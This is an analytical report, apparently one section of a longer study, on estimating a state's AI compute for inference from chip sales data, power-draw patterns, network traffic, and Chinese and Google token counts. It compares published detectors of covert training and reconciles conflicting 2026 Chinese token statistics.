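Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips exist from manufacturers' financial reports, analysts' research and news coverage. It then estimates who owns them from company disclosures and reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten drew on this work to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers, counted as a group, and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown companies.

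About 22% of the chips were therefore not linked to a named company, but most of these are probably not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of them, and estimate that about a million, or 5% of the total, would remain unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since a million chips is more than four times what the million agents would need, but one owner is unlikely to hold them all.

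An analyst who knows who owns a chip may still not know who uses it. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. Its "China" category refers to companies based in China, not to government ownership, and leaves out compute that those companies rent abroad. The data also don't record where chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Analysts would need the same breakdown for a foreign government's program, but that government has much less reason to disclose it.

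Epoch AI's main China figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which it estimates separately. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis's data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1 kilowatt each, that is more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is secondhand and the conversion is rough, but the smuggled chips could provide at least as much computing capacity as the recorded ones.

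The data also arrive too slowly to show a short project. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be when it delivers them to a company that assembles servers. The chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data center and begin running. If a state moves its existing chips to a new task, there is no purchase to record.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so 100,000 H20s count as only about 15,000 H100-equivalents. In the worked example, the H20s would generate as many tokens as 130,000 H100s, nearly nine times the recorded number. To estimate how much inference a country can run, an analyst should also add up its chips' memory and bandwidth.

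With that correction, sales totals can rule out some large programs. A country that has acquired 20,000 H100s by every route, and rents none abroad, can't keep a million agents running on a model with 100 billion active parameters. It could still run a hundred cryptographic projects a year, which take an average of 570 chips. China's recorded purchases alone are too large to rule out any of the programs described earlier.

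## Power and network patterns of training and inference

Purchase records can show that a country has enough chips for a large program, but not what the chips are doing. A data center's second-by-second power draw can reveal more, because a large training run makes thousands of chips work and wait in step. Inspectors with a good meter at the site could probably detect that pattern. Inference has no such pattern, and most of the differences between a state's inference and a company's can't be observed from outside the building.

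### The cadence of training

The chips in an ordinary large training run exchange results about once a second. They draw more power while computing than while exchanging results or waiting for slower chips, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls at the same rate.

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A steady cycle appears as a narrow peak, called a line. Training produces a line at the frequency with which the chips repeat their cycle.

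Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this load in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effect on electricity grids. In their model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, computing takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. They took these values from earlier studies because no measurements from the newest data centers were public.

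Other estimates give larger or slower swings. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses cycles of one to ten seconds and a swing of 667 watts per H100, which would come to 67 megawatts for 100,000 chips. But there is little doubt that the cycle exists. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) presents recordings from real facilities, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions swings of tens of megawatts during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1.

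The line is strong because the chips' power swings add up. Suppose each of 10,000 chips varies by 200 watts. If they vary in step, the site's load varies by 2 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel and the load typically varies by only about 20 kilowatts, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows with the square root of the number of chips. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of up to 16 servers, each with four H100s, ten times a second. When they fine-tuned a language model, the fluctuations grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the chips work in step.

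The power draw of a server that answers users' requests also fluctuates. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, give 80 to 90% of a chip's rated power for prefill (reading the prompt) and 40 to 60% for decode (writing the answer). But requests arrive at different times, so one server may be in prefill while another is in decode and a third is idle. Serving software also adds requests to a batch and removes them at every step, which breaks up any regular cycle.

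Wilkins and colleagues estimated the power use of a whole site by combining power traces measured on servers with records of real traffic from Microsoft's cloud. The fluctuations shrank from 58% of the average load for one server to 13% for the site. If the servers had varied independently, the figure would have fallen below 6% with only a hundred of them. Most of the remaining fluctuation probably comes from the daily rise and fall in demand, which affects every server at once.

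### Detecting training with a facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model to generate the training load for their simulated sites. At each site, one dominant job, either a training run or inference, takes 90% of the power for AI work, and small training and fine-tuning jobs take the rest. Their test uses the total power to determine which kind of job is dominant, and it detected at least 96% of simulated training runs in five-minute observations.

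The cadence of a real run drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can lengthen every cycle for seconds or hours, and the line in the spectrum moves. The test therefore cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds, computes a spectrum for each, and looks for a path from piece to piece that stays on a strong peak without jumping around. It gives each path a score:

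score = (sum of peak strengths − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of pieces

The strength of a peak is the logarithm of its power relative to the median in the same piece, and one step is a sixteenth of a hertz. A line that drifts slowly keeps a high score because following it takes few steps. Random fluctuations can be strong in any single piece, but a path that follows them has to jump back and forth, which lowers its score. The test reports training when the best path scores above a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference sites exceed.

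The test detected every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, based on finding one tall peak across the whole five minutes, detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% with 0.4 Hz of drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the test caught only 33% of runs. When each reading was averaged over a full second, it caught 32%, because the high and low parts of the cycle then cancel. The test also searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it would miss a run whose chips exchange results every five seconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that inspectors could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces of the recording.

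The inference half of the simulation is less well supported than the training half. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own, and they have not checked it against measured power traces. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, which makes the test harder, but assumed it has no regular cycle, which makes the test easier. They acknowledge that some real inference may have one. Servers that only read prompts could produce a cycle under a steady load, as could offline batch inference, in which an operator submits many prompts at once, for example to evaluate a new model.

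The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to the simulated inference, and the rate at a real site could be higher. Public measurements are still scarce. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides new power traces for fine-tuning and inference, but these are chip-level traces, and a facility meter would record the combined load of thousands of chips.

### Sensors closer to the chips

A sensor on a single chip gives a much cleaner signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. The most distinctive part of training was the step that updates the model's weights. That step draws less power than the rest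 of the training cycle, probably because memory speed limits it, and inference has no equivalent step.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that learned to separate training from everything else using measurements Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The classifier read nine of these measurements once a second and used no extra hardware. The method works only if the operator can't falsify the readings, and preventing that would require new protections in the hardware.

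Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector flags anything that looks different, so inspectors need good recordings of all the permitted work but no examples of forbidden work. When Kimpson recorded only the writing of answers, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

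| Study | Sensor | Data | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility power meter | Simulated sites | At least 96% of training runs caught, 1% false alarms | A trusted meter on the site's supply |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | 930 five-second recordings | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | The inside of the server |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% sorted correctly as training or not | Readings that the operator can't falsify |
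| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 episodes of undeclared training caught, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | The inside of the server, and recordings of permitted work |

Both current-probe studies used a single H200, so it isn't clear how well their detectors would work on other chips. The telemetry classifier rests on broader evidence, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs as training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing only inference would have about 300 of them flagged at any time. Operators can weaken all of these signals, though doing so has drawbacks. Some already smooth their power draw to protect the grid and their own equipment, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes.

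### How much computation a power trace can rule out

A meter also records total energy, and every operation uses some, so the total may limit how much computing a site could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how tight that limit is in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In their setup, an operator declares a workload, inspectors accept that it ran, and the question is how much undeclared work could have run alongside it.

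The answer is loose because the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mainly because some number formats take far more energy than others. The data matter too. Inspectors therefore know the energy of the declared work only within a range, and the width of that range could have paid for something else:

undeclared operations ≤ uncertainty in the energy of declared work and overhead ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

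The undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the amount of undeclared work that could go undetected as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, inspectors with only a meter and a check on the number format can't rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The share can exceed one because undeclared work could use a faster format. This worst case assumes several unfavorable conditions occur together, which may be impossible. In an experiment, the researchers ran undeclared work equal to 0.41 times that capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain, so the true limit lies between the two figures.

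With much more cooperation, inspectors could rerun the declared work on their own chips, which would lower the limit to 0.34. This requires knowing how fast the operator's chips were running, and no method of establishing that is ready for use. The limit falls to 0.059 under the further assumptions that the undeclared work resembles the calculations of a real language model and that the chip was warm and in use throughout.

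Even a share of 0.059 is large enough to include some of the projects described earlier. If the same share applied to a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors couldn't exclude undeclared work equal to 590 chips at full speed. The hypothetical year of 100 cryptographic projects took an average of 570 chips, which would run well below full speed. This is only a rough guide, because the measurements come from individual A100s and Kimpson and colleagues have no equivalent for a whole facility.

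The limit also applies only to undeclared work. If a government declares that a site runs inference and then uses the site to search for weaknesses in a cipher, the limit does not apply, because the government has declared that computation.

### Inference as the innocent explanation

All of these detectors are designed to detect training. The facility test takes inference as the site's normal state and checks for departures from it. Rahman and Tajdari group inference with video processing and cryptocurrency mining as "not training", which makes sense for the agreements they have in mind. One proposal they cite would restrict large training runs and allow inference.

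Even a detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not much help an analyst worried about test-time scaling. The analyst might believe there is a 20% chance that a site is mainly training a model, a 76% chance that it is serving customers, and a 4% chance that it is running inference for a strategic program. If the detector finds no training, the chance of commercial serving rises to 95% and that of a strategic program to 5%. Commercial serving is still 19 times as likely as a strategic program, as it was before the test.

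Some methods can distinguish one kind of inference from another. When Kimpson gave the detector only recordings of answers being written as examples, it flagged every recording of prompts being read. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that identifies families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, though it slows the chip at least 13-fold. Inspectors could perhaps use such methods to check which type of model a site runs or how much it reads, but they couldn't tell whether a model was looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it.

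### Daily rhythm

Commercial and strategic inference might still differ in when they draw power. Li, Mughees and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids*, describe inference load as driven by user behavior and the time of day. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1-megawatt inference site, using request patterns published by Microsoft. The load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m., and was lower at weekends. A state working through a list of problems does not depend on customer requests, so it can run its chips around the clock.

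But a busy commercial site also has a fairly flat load. In the simulation, peak power was twice the average when the servers were in use 40% of the time and only 1.2 times the average at 80%, because the busier servers had little spare capacity to meet peaks in demand. A simulated site that ran only training and fine-tuning jobs had almost the same ratio at 80%. It too had a daily rhythm at moderate use, because people submit more jobs during the day. A strategic program's load can also follow office hours. If thousands of staff officers use AI agents at their desks, the load will look much like that of a large company.

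A strategic program that shares a commercial site could change the site's daily pattern of power use. Suppose the load normally falls from 80 megawatts in the evening to 40 before dawn, and the government starts using 10 megawatts of idle capacity every night. The minimum rises to 50 megawatts while the peak stays the same. The local utility could see this in its records, but it would see the same change if the company began to evaluate new models overnight, generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, or serve customers in another time zone.

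From outside the fence, the daily rhythm is hard to follow without those records, because thermal satellites pass too rarely.

### Traffic in and out

A chatbot sends its answers to users, while a program that makes thousands of attempts at a proof may send out only the one that worked. The proof program would then have much less external traffic than the chatbot for the same amount of computing.

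This difference is hard to use because text takes up so little space. Suppose 10,000 H100s run a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% of their peak speed, generating about 5 million tokens a second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is 20 megabytes (160 megabits) a second, less than many home internet connections can carry. If the same chips work on tasks of 100 million tokens and send out a 10,000-token report on each, the traffic falls by a factor of 10,000. But at a commercial data center that also hosts files or video, other traffic could easily hide whether the text is there.

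Training across several sites sends much more data between them. One exchange of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, as much data as the 10,000 chips would produce as text in almost three hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors use this difference by limiting the external connections of a group of, say, 128 chips so that text could pass but training updates could not.

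Some strategic programs would have more traffic than a chatbot. An agency that reads 10,000 tokens a day from each of 10 million people would receive about 400 gigabytes a day, or 37 megabits a second. That program would need about 810 chips, by earlier estimates, so it would receive about three times as much data per chip as the chatbot sends out. An agency that breaks into computer networks also has to communicate with its targets.

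A foreign intelligence service could measure the volume of traffic by tapping the site's cables or gaining access to a telecommunications company, but not from satellite images. It would also need to estimate how heavily the chips were being used. A busy site with little external traffic is probably not serving the public, but it could be training a model, generating training data, running scientific simulations or evaluating a commercial product. Commercial reasoning models can also generate many tokens for each one the customer receives, so their traffic per unit of compute is low. Heavy traffic doesn't rule out a strategic program, since the government may be using only a tenth of the site.

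### Batch size and answer length

A state that can wait hours for results can process requests in larger batches than a chatbot company, whose users want quick answers. Vercellino and colleagues expected this difference to affect power draw, with offline batches running close to the chips' rated power and live services drawing less on average and varying more.

Measurements of a model with 70 billion parameters show that the difference in power draw between offline batches and a live service disappears once the service is busy. The model ran on a server rated at about 3.5 kilowatts. With offline batches, the server's power draw stopped rising at about 2.8 kilowatts, once a batch contained about 325 prompts. When prompts arrived continuously, as they would from users, it reached about the same level at 25 prompts a second. A draw of 2.8 kilowatts therefore doesn't reveal whether a server is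 processing offline batches or running a live service.

Kimpson and colleagues warn that very large offline batches can have a cycle like that of training, so a facility meter might pick them up if all the chips processed them in step. An inspector could then mistake a strategic program for a training run. The meter would show the same pattern if a company ran a large evaluation or processed a library of documents.

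Strategic work may also involve longer answers, because hard problems take more reasoning. When Vercellino and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length, the work took about twice as long, but average power changed much less. At a site where new requests keep arriving, longer answers mostly mean that the same chips finish fewer requests in a given time.

The balance between reading (prefill) and writing (decode) has a somewhat larger effect, because prefill draws more power. If prefill draws 85% of rated power and decode draws 50%, near the middle of the ranges that Wilkins and colleagues give, then doubling the chips' time on prefill from 20% to 40% would raise their average power from 57% to 64% of the rated figure. AI data centers usually differ from one another by more than that. Strategic work could also shift the balance either way, because a model spends most of its time on decode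 when it writes long proofs and more of it on prefill when it reads intercepted messages.

An observer outside a data center cannot see batch size or answer length. Someone who tapped the network cables could estimate the length of the delivered answers, but the reasoning behind them may never leave the building. Inspectors with sensors on the servers could learn more, though commercial workloads also vary widely. For example, coding agents read very long histories, and ChatGPT Pro subscribers can have a model think for hours about a single question.

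### Meters inside the fence and observers outside it

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) distinguishes four places to measure a data center's load: the chips' own telemetry, the racks or servers, the main switchboard, and the connection to the grid. Only the grid connection might be accessible to someone who can't enter the building. The current probes must go inside a server, and the telemetry comes from chips that the operator controls. A facility meter could sit at the switchboard or the grid connection, but inspectors would need permission to install it and a way to prevent tampering.

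Governments might grant that access as part of an agreement on AI. A foreign intelligence service that wants early warning usually lacks it, so the detection rates in the table are weak evidence of what it could achieve.

Such a service might steal the utility's records. Billing data typically average the load over many minutes, which is enough to show the daily rhythm but far too coarse to show the cadence of training. Averaging over even one second made the facility test miss two-thirds of the runs.

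Grid companies also have faster instruments. Ko and Zhu cite monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to grid oscillations near 1 Hz, so the cadence can sometimes be detected beyond the site. A foreign intelligence service with a sensor elsewhere on the same grid might detect it too, but it would have to separate one site's oscillation from those of power stations, factories and other data centers. That is a much harder problem than Kimpson and colleagues simulated. The oscillations may also become smaller in future. Southern Company, an American utility, now limits the swings in a data center's power to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz.

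If the service succeeded, it would have found a training run. The site's line in the spectrum would disappear if the site stopped training and turned all its chips to a strategic program, but also if the company finished a new model and began selling it.

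## Token volumes and inference revenue as gauges of national capacity

Governments and companies publish totals for their data centers' output, such as the number of tokens processed and the revenue from them. An analyst can use these totals without access to any data center, and they can cover a whole country. But two Chinese institutes' figures for June 2026 differ almost threefold, and converting either figure into a number of chips requires assumptions that affect the estimate even more.

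### The published counts

China's National Bureau of Statistics put the country's daily use at about 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 and 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Jiang (2026) adds in *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* that daily use passed 140 trillion in March 2026, or roughly 100,000 tokens per person. The Chinese press usually puts the June figure at 500 trillion.

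Google's monthly totals go back about as far. The newsletter Interconnects (2025), citing a slide from the company's developer conference, gives 9.7 trillion tokens for April 2024, 90 trillion for December 2024 and more than 480 trillion for April 2025. These totals cover all of Google's AI products and all kinds of data, including images and sound. In May 2026 Epoch AI quoted a Google figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second, which is about 3.2 quadrillion (3.2×10^15) a month, or about 330 times the April 2024 total.

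Figures for other companies are older. Microsoft's cloud processed over 100 trillion tokens in one quarter in early 2025, half of them in the quarter's final month, according to Interconnects. OpenAI's models wrote about 100 billion words a day in February 2024, or roughly 4 trillion tokens a month. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Baidu were approaching a trillion tokens a day in 2025, though Interconnects found only one source for that. When totals grow several-fold a year, figures this old can't serve as a baseline for late 2026.

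| Count | Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| China, National Bureau of Statistics | early 2024 | 100 billion |
| China, National Bureau of Statistics | end of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| China, National Bureau of Statistics | March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| China, lower figure | June 2026 | 175 trillion |
| China, higher figure | June 2026 | 500 trillion |
| Google | April 2024 | 0.3 trillion |
| Google | April 2025 | 16 trillion |
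| Google | May 2026 | 100 trillion |
| World, estimate by the newsletter Exponential View | published May 2026 | 440 trillion |

New users can account for only a small part of the growth in China's token volume. A little over half of the population now uses generative AI, according to survey data in 央视网's *前三季度数字产业收入超32万亿元 同比增长14.8%* (2026). Even 175 trillion tokens a day, spread over 700 million people, comes to 250,000 tokens each, or nearly 190,000 words. Nobody reads that much, so software must process most of these tokens in the background.

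Agents are the most likely cause. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (Wang, 2026) cites a China CITIC Bank estimate that an agent uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens on one task as a chatbot does in an ordinary session. A single product can also change the total. Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model recorded 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2 (TechNode, *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026).

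If a state turned to larger inference budgets, national statistics might show a sharp rise in tokens per user. Chinese businesses and consumers have already produced such a rise, which makes it a less useful sign for an analyst looking for test-time scaling.

### Two figures for June 2026

The 500 trillion figure comes from an October report on the performance of token services by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. According to 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026), CAICT put daily token consumption within China at about 500 trillion in June, nearly four times the December 2025 level. Another institute under the same ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), gave a figure of just over 175 trillion for the same month, according to 央视新闻's *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).

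Neither account says which companies supplied data, or whether the total includes free chatbots, companies' internal use and cached text. The state broadcaster CCTV reported both numbers a few months apart. 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* shows that CCTV's August report of 500 trillion did not name the organization that did the count.

A wider definition alone can't reconcile CAICT's figure with CCID's. "Nearly four times" implies that CAICT's figure for December was a little over 125 trillion, only about a quarter more than the statistics bureau's 100 trillion. If CAICT used the same wider definition in both months, and all services grew at the same rate, the bureau's narrower count would have reached nearly 400 trillion by June, more than double CCID's figure. Either CAICT's coverage widened during the first half of 2026, or CCID used old data or left out the services that grew fastest.

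CAICT was still using the bureau's March figure of 140 trillion in the summer. Its deputy head cited the figure on television in July, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), and its report on green computing repeated it in August, according to 文's *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (2026). If 125, 140 and 500 trillion belonged to one series, usage would have grown by 12% from December to March and then 3.6-fold from March to June. Such a jump is possible, since many people in China had begun running an open-source agent called OpenClaw continuously, but a change in what the figures cover seems at least as likely.

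The world total also makes the higher figure look doubtful. Exponential View estimated 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, or about 440 trillion a day, which is less than CAICT's number for China alone. Even if the world total had doubled by June, China would account for more than half of it.

Data from Jiangsu province weakly support the same conclusion. Jiangsu estimates that its monthly use passed 450 trillion tokens in October, up 30% from September, according to 钛媒体's *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿*. That is about 14.5 trillion a day, which would be 8% of CCID's national figure for June but only 3% of CAICT's. Jiangsu has about 8% of the country's AI computing capacity. The comparison is rough, because people in Jiangsu can use data centers elsewhere and the national total must have grown since June.

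Official publications haven't settled on either number. *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), an article in the newspaper 人民日报 about an industry ministry plan, repeated the 500 trillion in September. But a blue book for the World Internet Conference in November still ended its series at March's 140 trillion, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026). The ministry's own report for the third quarter says only that token calls rose greatly. An analyst should treat China's count for June as somewhere between 175 and 500 trillion, and should not read the jump from March as a surge in activity.

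The counting method could change again. China's National Data Administration describes tokens as "settlement units" that people can measure, price and trade, and Wang reports that officials are discussing standards for them. Common standards would make future counts easier to compare with one another but would probably cause another break in the series.

### From tokens to compute

The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token gives a first estimate of the compute behind a count:

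compute per day = tokens per day × 2 × active parameters

Processing 500 trillion tokens a day with models that have 30 billion active parameters takes 3×10^25 FLOP a day, or about 350 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s). China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaFLOP/s of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Processing the tokens would therefore use 16% of that capacity.

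That share depends directly on the size of the models, which the counts don't include. It would be 5% if the models averaged 10 billion active parameters and 53% if they averaged 100 billion. Large open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.6 have 30 to 40 billion, but companies use much smaller ones for simple jobs, such as sorting messages or summarizing search results.

The first estimate also assumes that chips run at peak speed and compute every token afresh. The work requires more chips at the speeds assumed in earlier examples, which were 40% of 16-bit peak for reading prompts and 10% for writing. Caching reduces the number of chips required.

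If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, and 80% of the input comes from a cache, then 20 of every 26 tokens counted come from the cache and only 6 need full computation. Epoch AI uses this ratio for coding agents and assumes this cache share when it calculates their cost. The table shows the share of China's reported capacity that 500 trillion tokens a day would use.

| Active parameters | No caching, peak speed | No caching, realistic speeds | 80% of input cached, realistic speeds |
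|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 30 billion | 16% | 44% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 53% | 148% | 46% |

With this amount of caching, the two corrections nearly cancel, so the result is close to the simple estimate. Without caching, the share almost triples. Models with 100 billion active parameters and no caching would need more capacity than China reports, so that combination is impossible if the chips are all in China. If CCID's 175 trillion is right, every share in the table falls by about two-thirds.

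The calculation still leaves out attention, and this omission matters more as texts get longer. Of the models CAICT monitored, 95.7% can accept at least 200,000 tokens at a time, up more than 76 percentage points from the end of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026). Most requests are surely much shorter than the maximum, but a few very long ones could add a lot of compute.

### What the official capacity figure means

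China's capacity series is steadier than its token series. Capacity was 2,185 exaFLOP/s at the end of June, 177% higher than a year earlier. *国家数据局：鼓励基于词元应用的商业模式创新* (郭, 2026) reported 2,400 from a National Data Administration event in late July. *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gave 2,450 for the end of July, and *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (新华网, 2026) gave 2,592 for the end of September.

None of these reports gives the number format used for the figure, which leaves the total ambiguous by a factor of two. 2,185 exaFLOP/s equals about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry counted 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if it counted 8-bit operations. The realistic speeds in the table are shares of 16-bit peak, so an 8-bit figure would double the shares in the last two columns. The middle estimate with caching, for example, would rise from 14% to 27%.

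Xinhua also reported that China's computing facilities were 71.4% utilized. An analyst might subtract the compute used for commercial tokens and treat the remainder as a possible sign of a hidden program. If the rate applies to AI chips, about 1,560 exaFLOP/s of capacity was in use in June. In the 30-billion-parameter case, 500 trillion tokens would occupy 300 exaFLOP/s of that with caching and 970 without. That would leave 590 to 1,260 exaFLOP/s unexplained, equivalent to roughly 600,000 to 1.3 million H100s at 16-bit speed.

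That remainder is several times larger than the 225,000 H100s that a million agents need with good caching, but it isn't evidence that such a program exists. Training, experiments, recommendation systems and scientific computing could account for it. The 71.4% utilization rate also covers computing facilities of all kinds, and the rate for AI chips alone may be quite different. It may also measure the share of chips rented out, whether or not they are busy. Uncertainty over model size weakens the method just as much. With caching, a change from 10 to 100 billion active parameters raises the estimated compute for commercial tokens by 900 exaFLOP/s, about four times what the million agents would use.

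National electricity statistics don't narrow this down, because AI is a small part of them. All of China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 19 gigawatts, according to CAICT figures reported by 文. At Horinger's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the AI capacity of June 2026 would draw between 2.3 and 4.6 gigawatts, depending on the number format, so most of the electricity must go to ordinary computing. Internet data services, a narrower category, used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours from the start of 2026 to mid-September, over 40% more than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻, while tokens nearly quadrupled in six months by CAICT's count.

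### An estimate from the supply side

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a known set of chips could produce. Its estimate covers the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. It assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72 and that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI considers about the slowest acceptable speed.

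The calculation starts with one GB200 rack that serves B users at once. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer. The arithmetic for the whole batch takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Moving the data takes 869 milliseconds to fetch the weights for each of the 1,000 steps, plus half a millisecond per user. The rack can do both at once, because the processors can read new prompts while decode waits for memory. The slower of the two therefore sets the pace:

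time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users, when a batch takes 1.3 seconds and the rack generates about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that makes everyone wait longer without increasing the rack's output.

Real systems are slower than this, so Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs of a closely related model on Nvidia chips, which achieved about 65% of peak speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. It also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one step. Its final estimate for a GB200 rack was 400,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the 27,000 racks would generate about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks would bring the total to 20 billion.

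The estimate drops to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, mainly because the rack has to process sixteen times as much input to generate the same 1,000 tokens. The longer input alone would cut output about sixteenfold. Most of the remaining factor of 2.5 probably comes from attention.

The range is much narrower if the count includes the tokens that models read, as the next table shows.

| Prompt length | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
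|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output tokens fall fortyfold from the first row to the last, but total tokens fall less than threefold. Total tokens are therefore a steadier guide to compute than output tokens alone, at least when models process every prompt from scratch. Caching undermines this advantage because cached tokens add to the total but require little computation.

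The table also helps establish which tokens China counts. CAICT's 500 trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion a second. If these were all output tokens, with 25,000-token prompts, China would need nearly all of the chips in Epoch AI's model. It has far fewer, so the figure must consist mostly of input tokens. This fits TechNode's description of the figure as a measure of total processing activity. Epoch AI thinks Google's figure very likely includes input too. If Google processes 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, its output would be only about 130 million tokens a second.

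If China's figure does include input, 3 to 9% of the chips in Epoch AI's model could handle it, or between 110,000 and 305,000 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s. At 16-bit speed they would make up 13 to 35% of China's reported capacity, which overlaps the 14 to 44% range in the earlier table for models of similar size. The two methods share some assumptions, and Chinese chips are less efficient than Nvidia's latest, but the overlap suggests that the conversion isn't wildly wrong.

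### Revenue as price times volume

Revenue has the advantage that listed companies must report it and auditors check it, but it equals the number of tokens sold multiplied by the price, and prices vary enormously. CAICT found an average "normalized" price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models released or sold in 2026 and 117.8 yuan for typical foreign ones, 澎湃新闻 reported. CAICT normalized the prices by converting the companies' different charging schemes to a common basis. The summary gives no unit, but companies usually price tokens by the million.

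On that assumption, a billion yuan of revenue corresponds to 74 trillion tokens at the Chinese price and 8.5 trillion at the foreign one, a ninefold difference. The difference in compute is probably smaller, because expensive models tend to be larger. Profit margins also differ. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models as gross profit, while the developer of Kimi K2.6 sells close to cost. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6, but with those margins it would cost less than four times as much to serve. Interconnects cited margins of 75% or more on some API services in 2025, which would leave at most a quarter of the revenue for computing.

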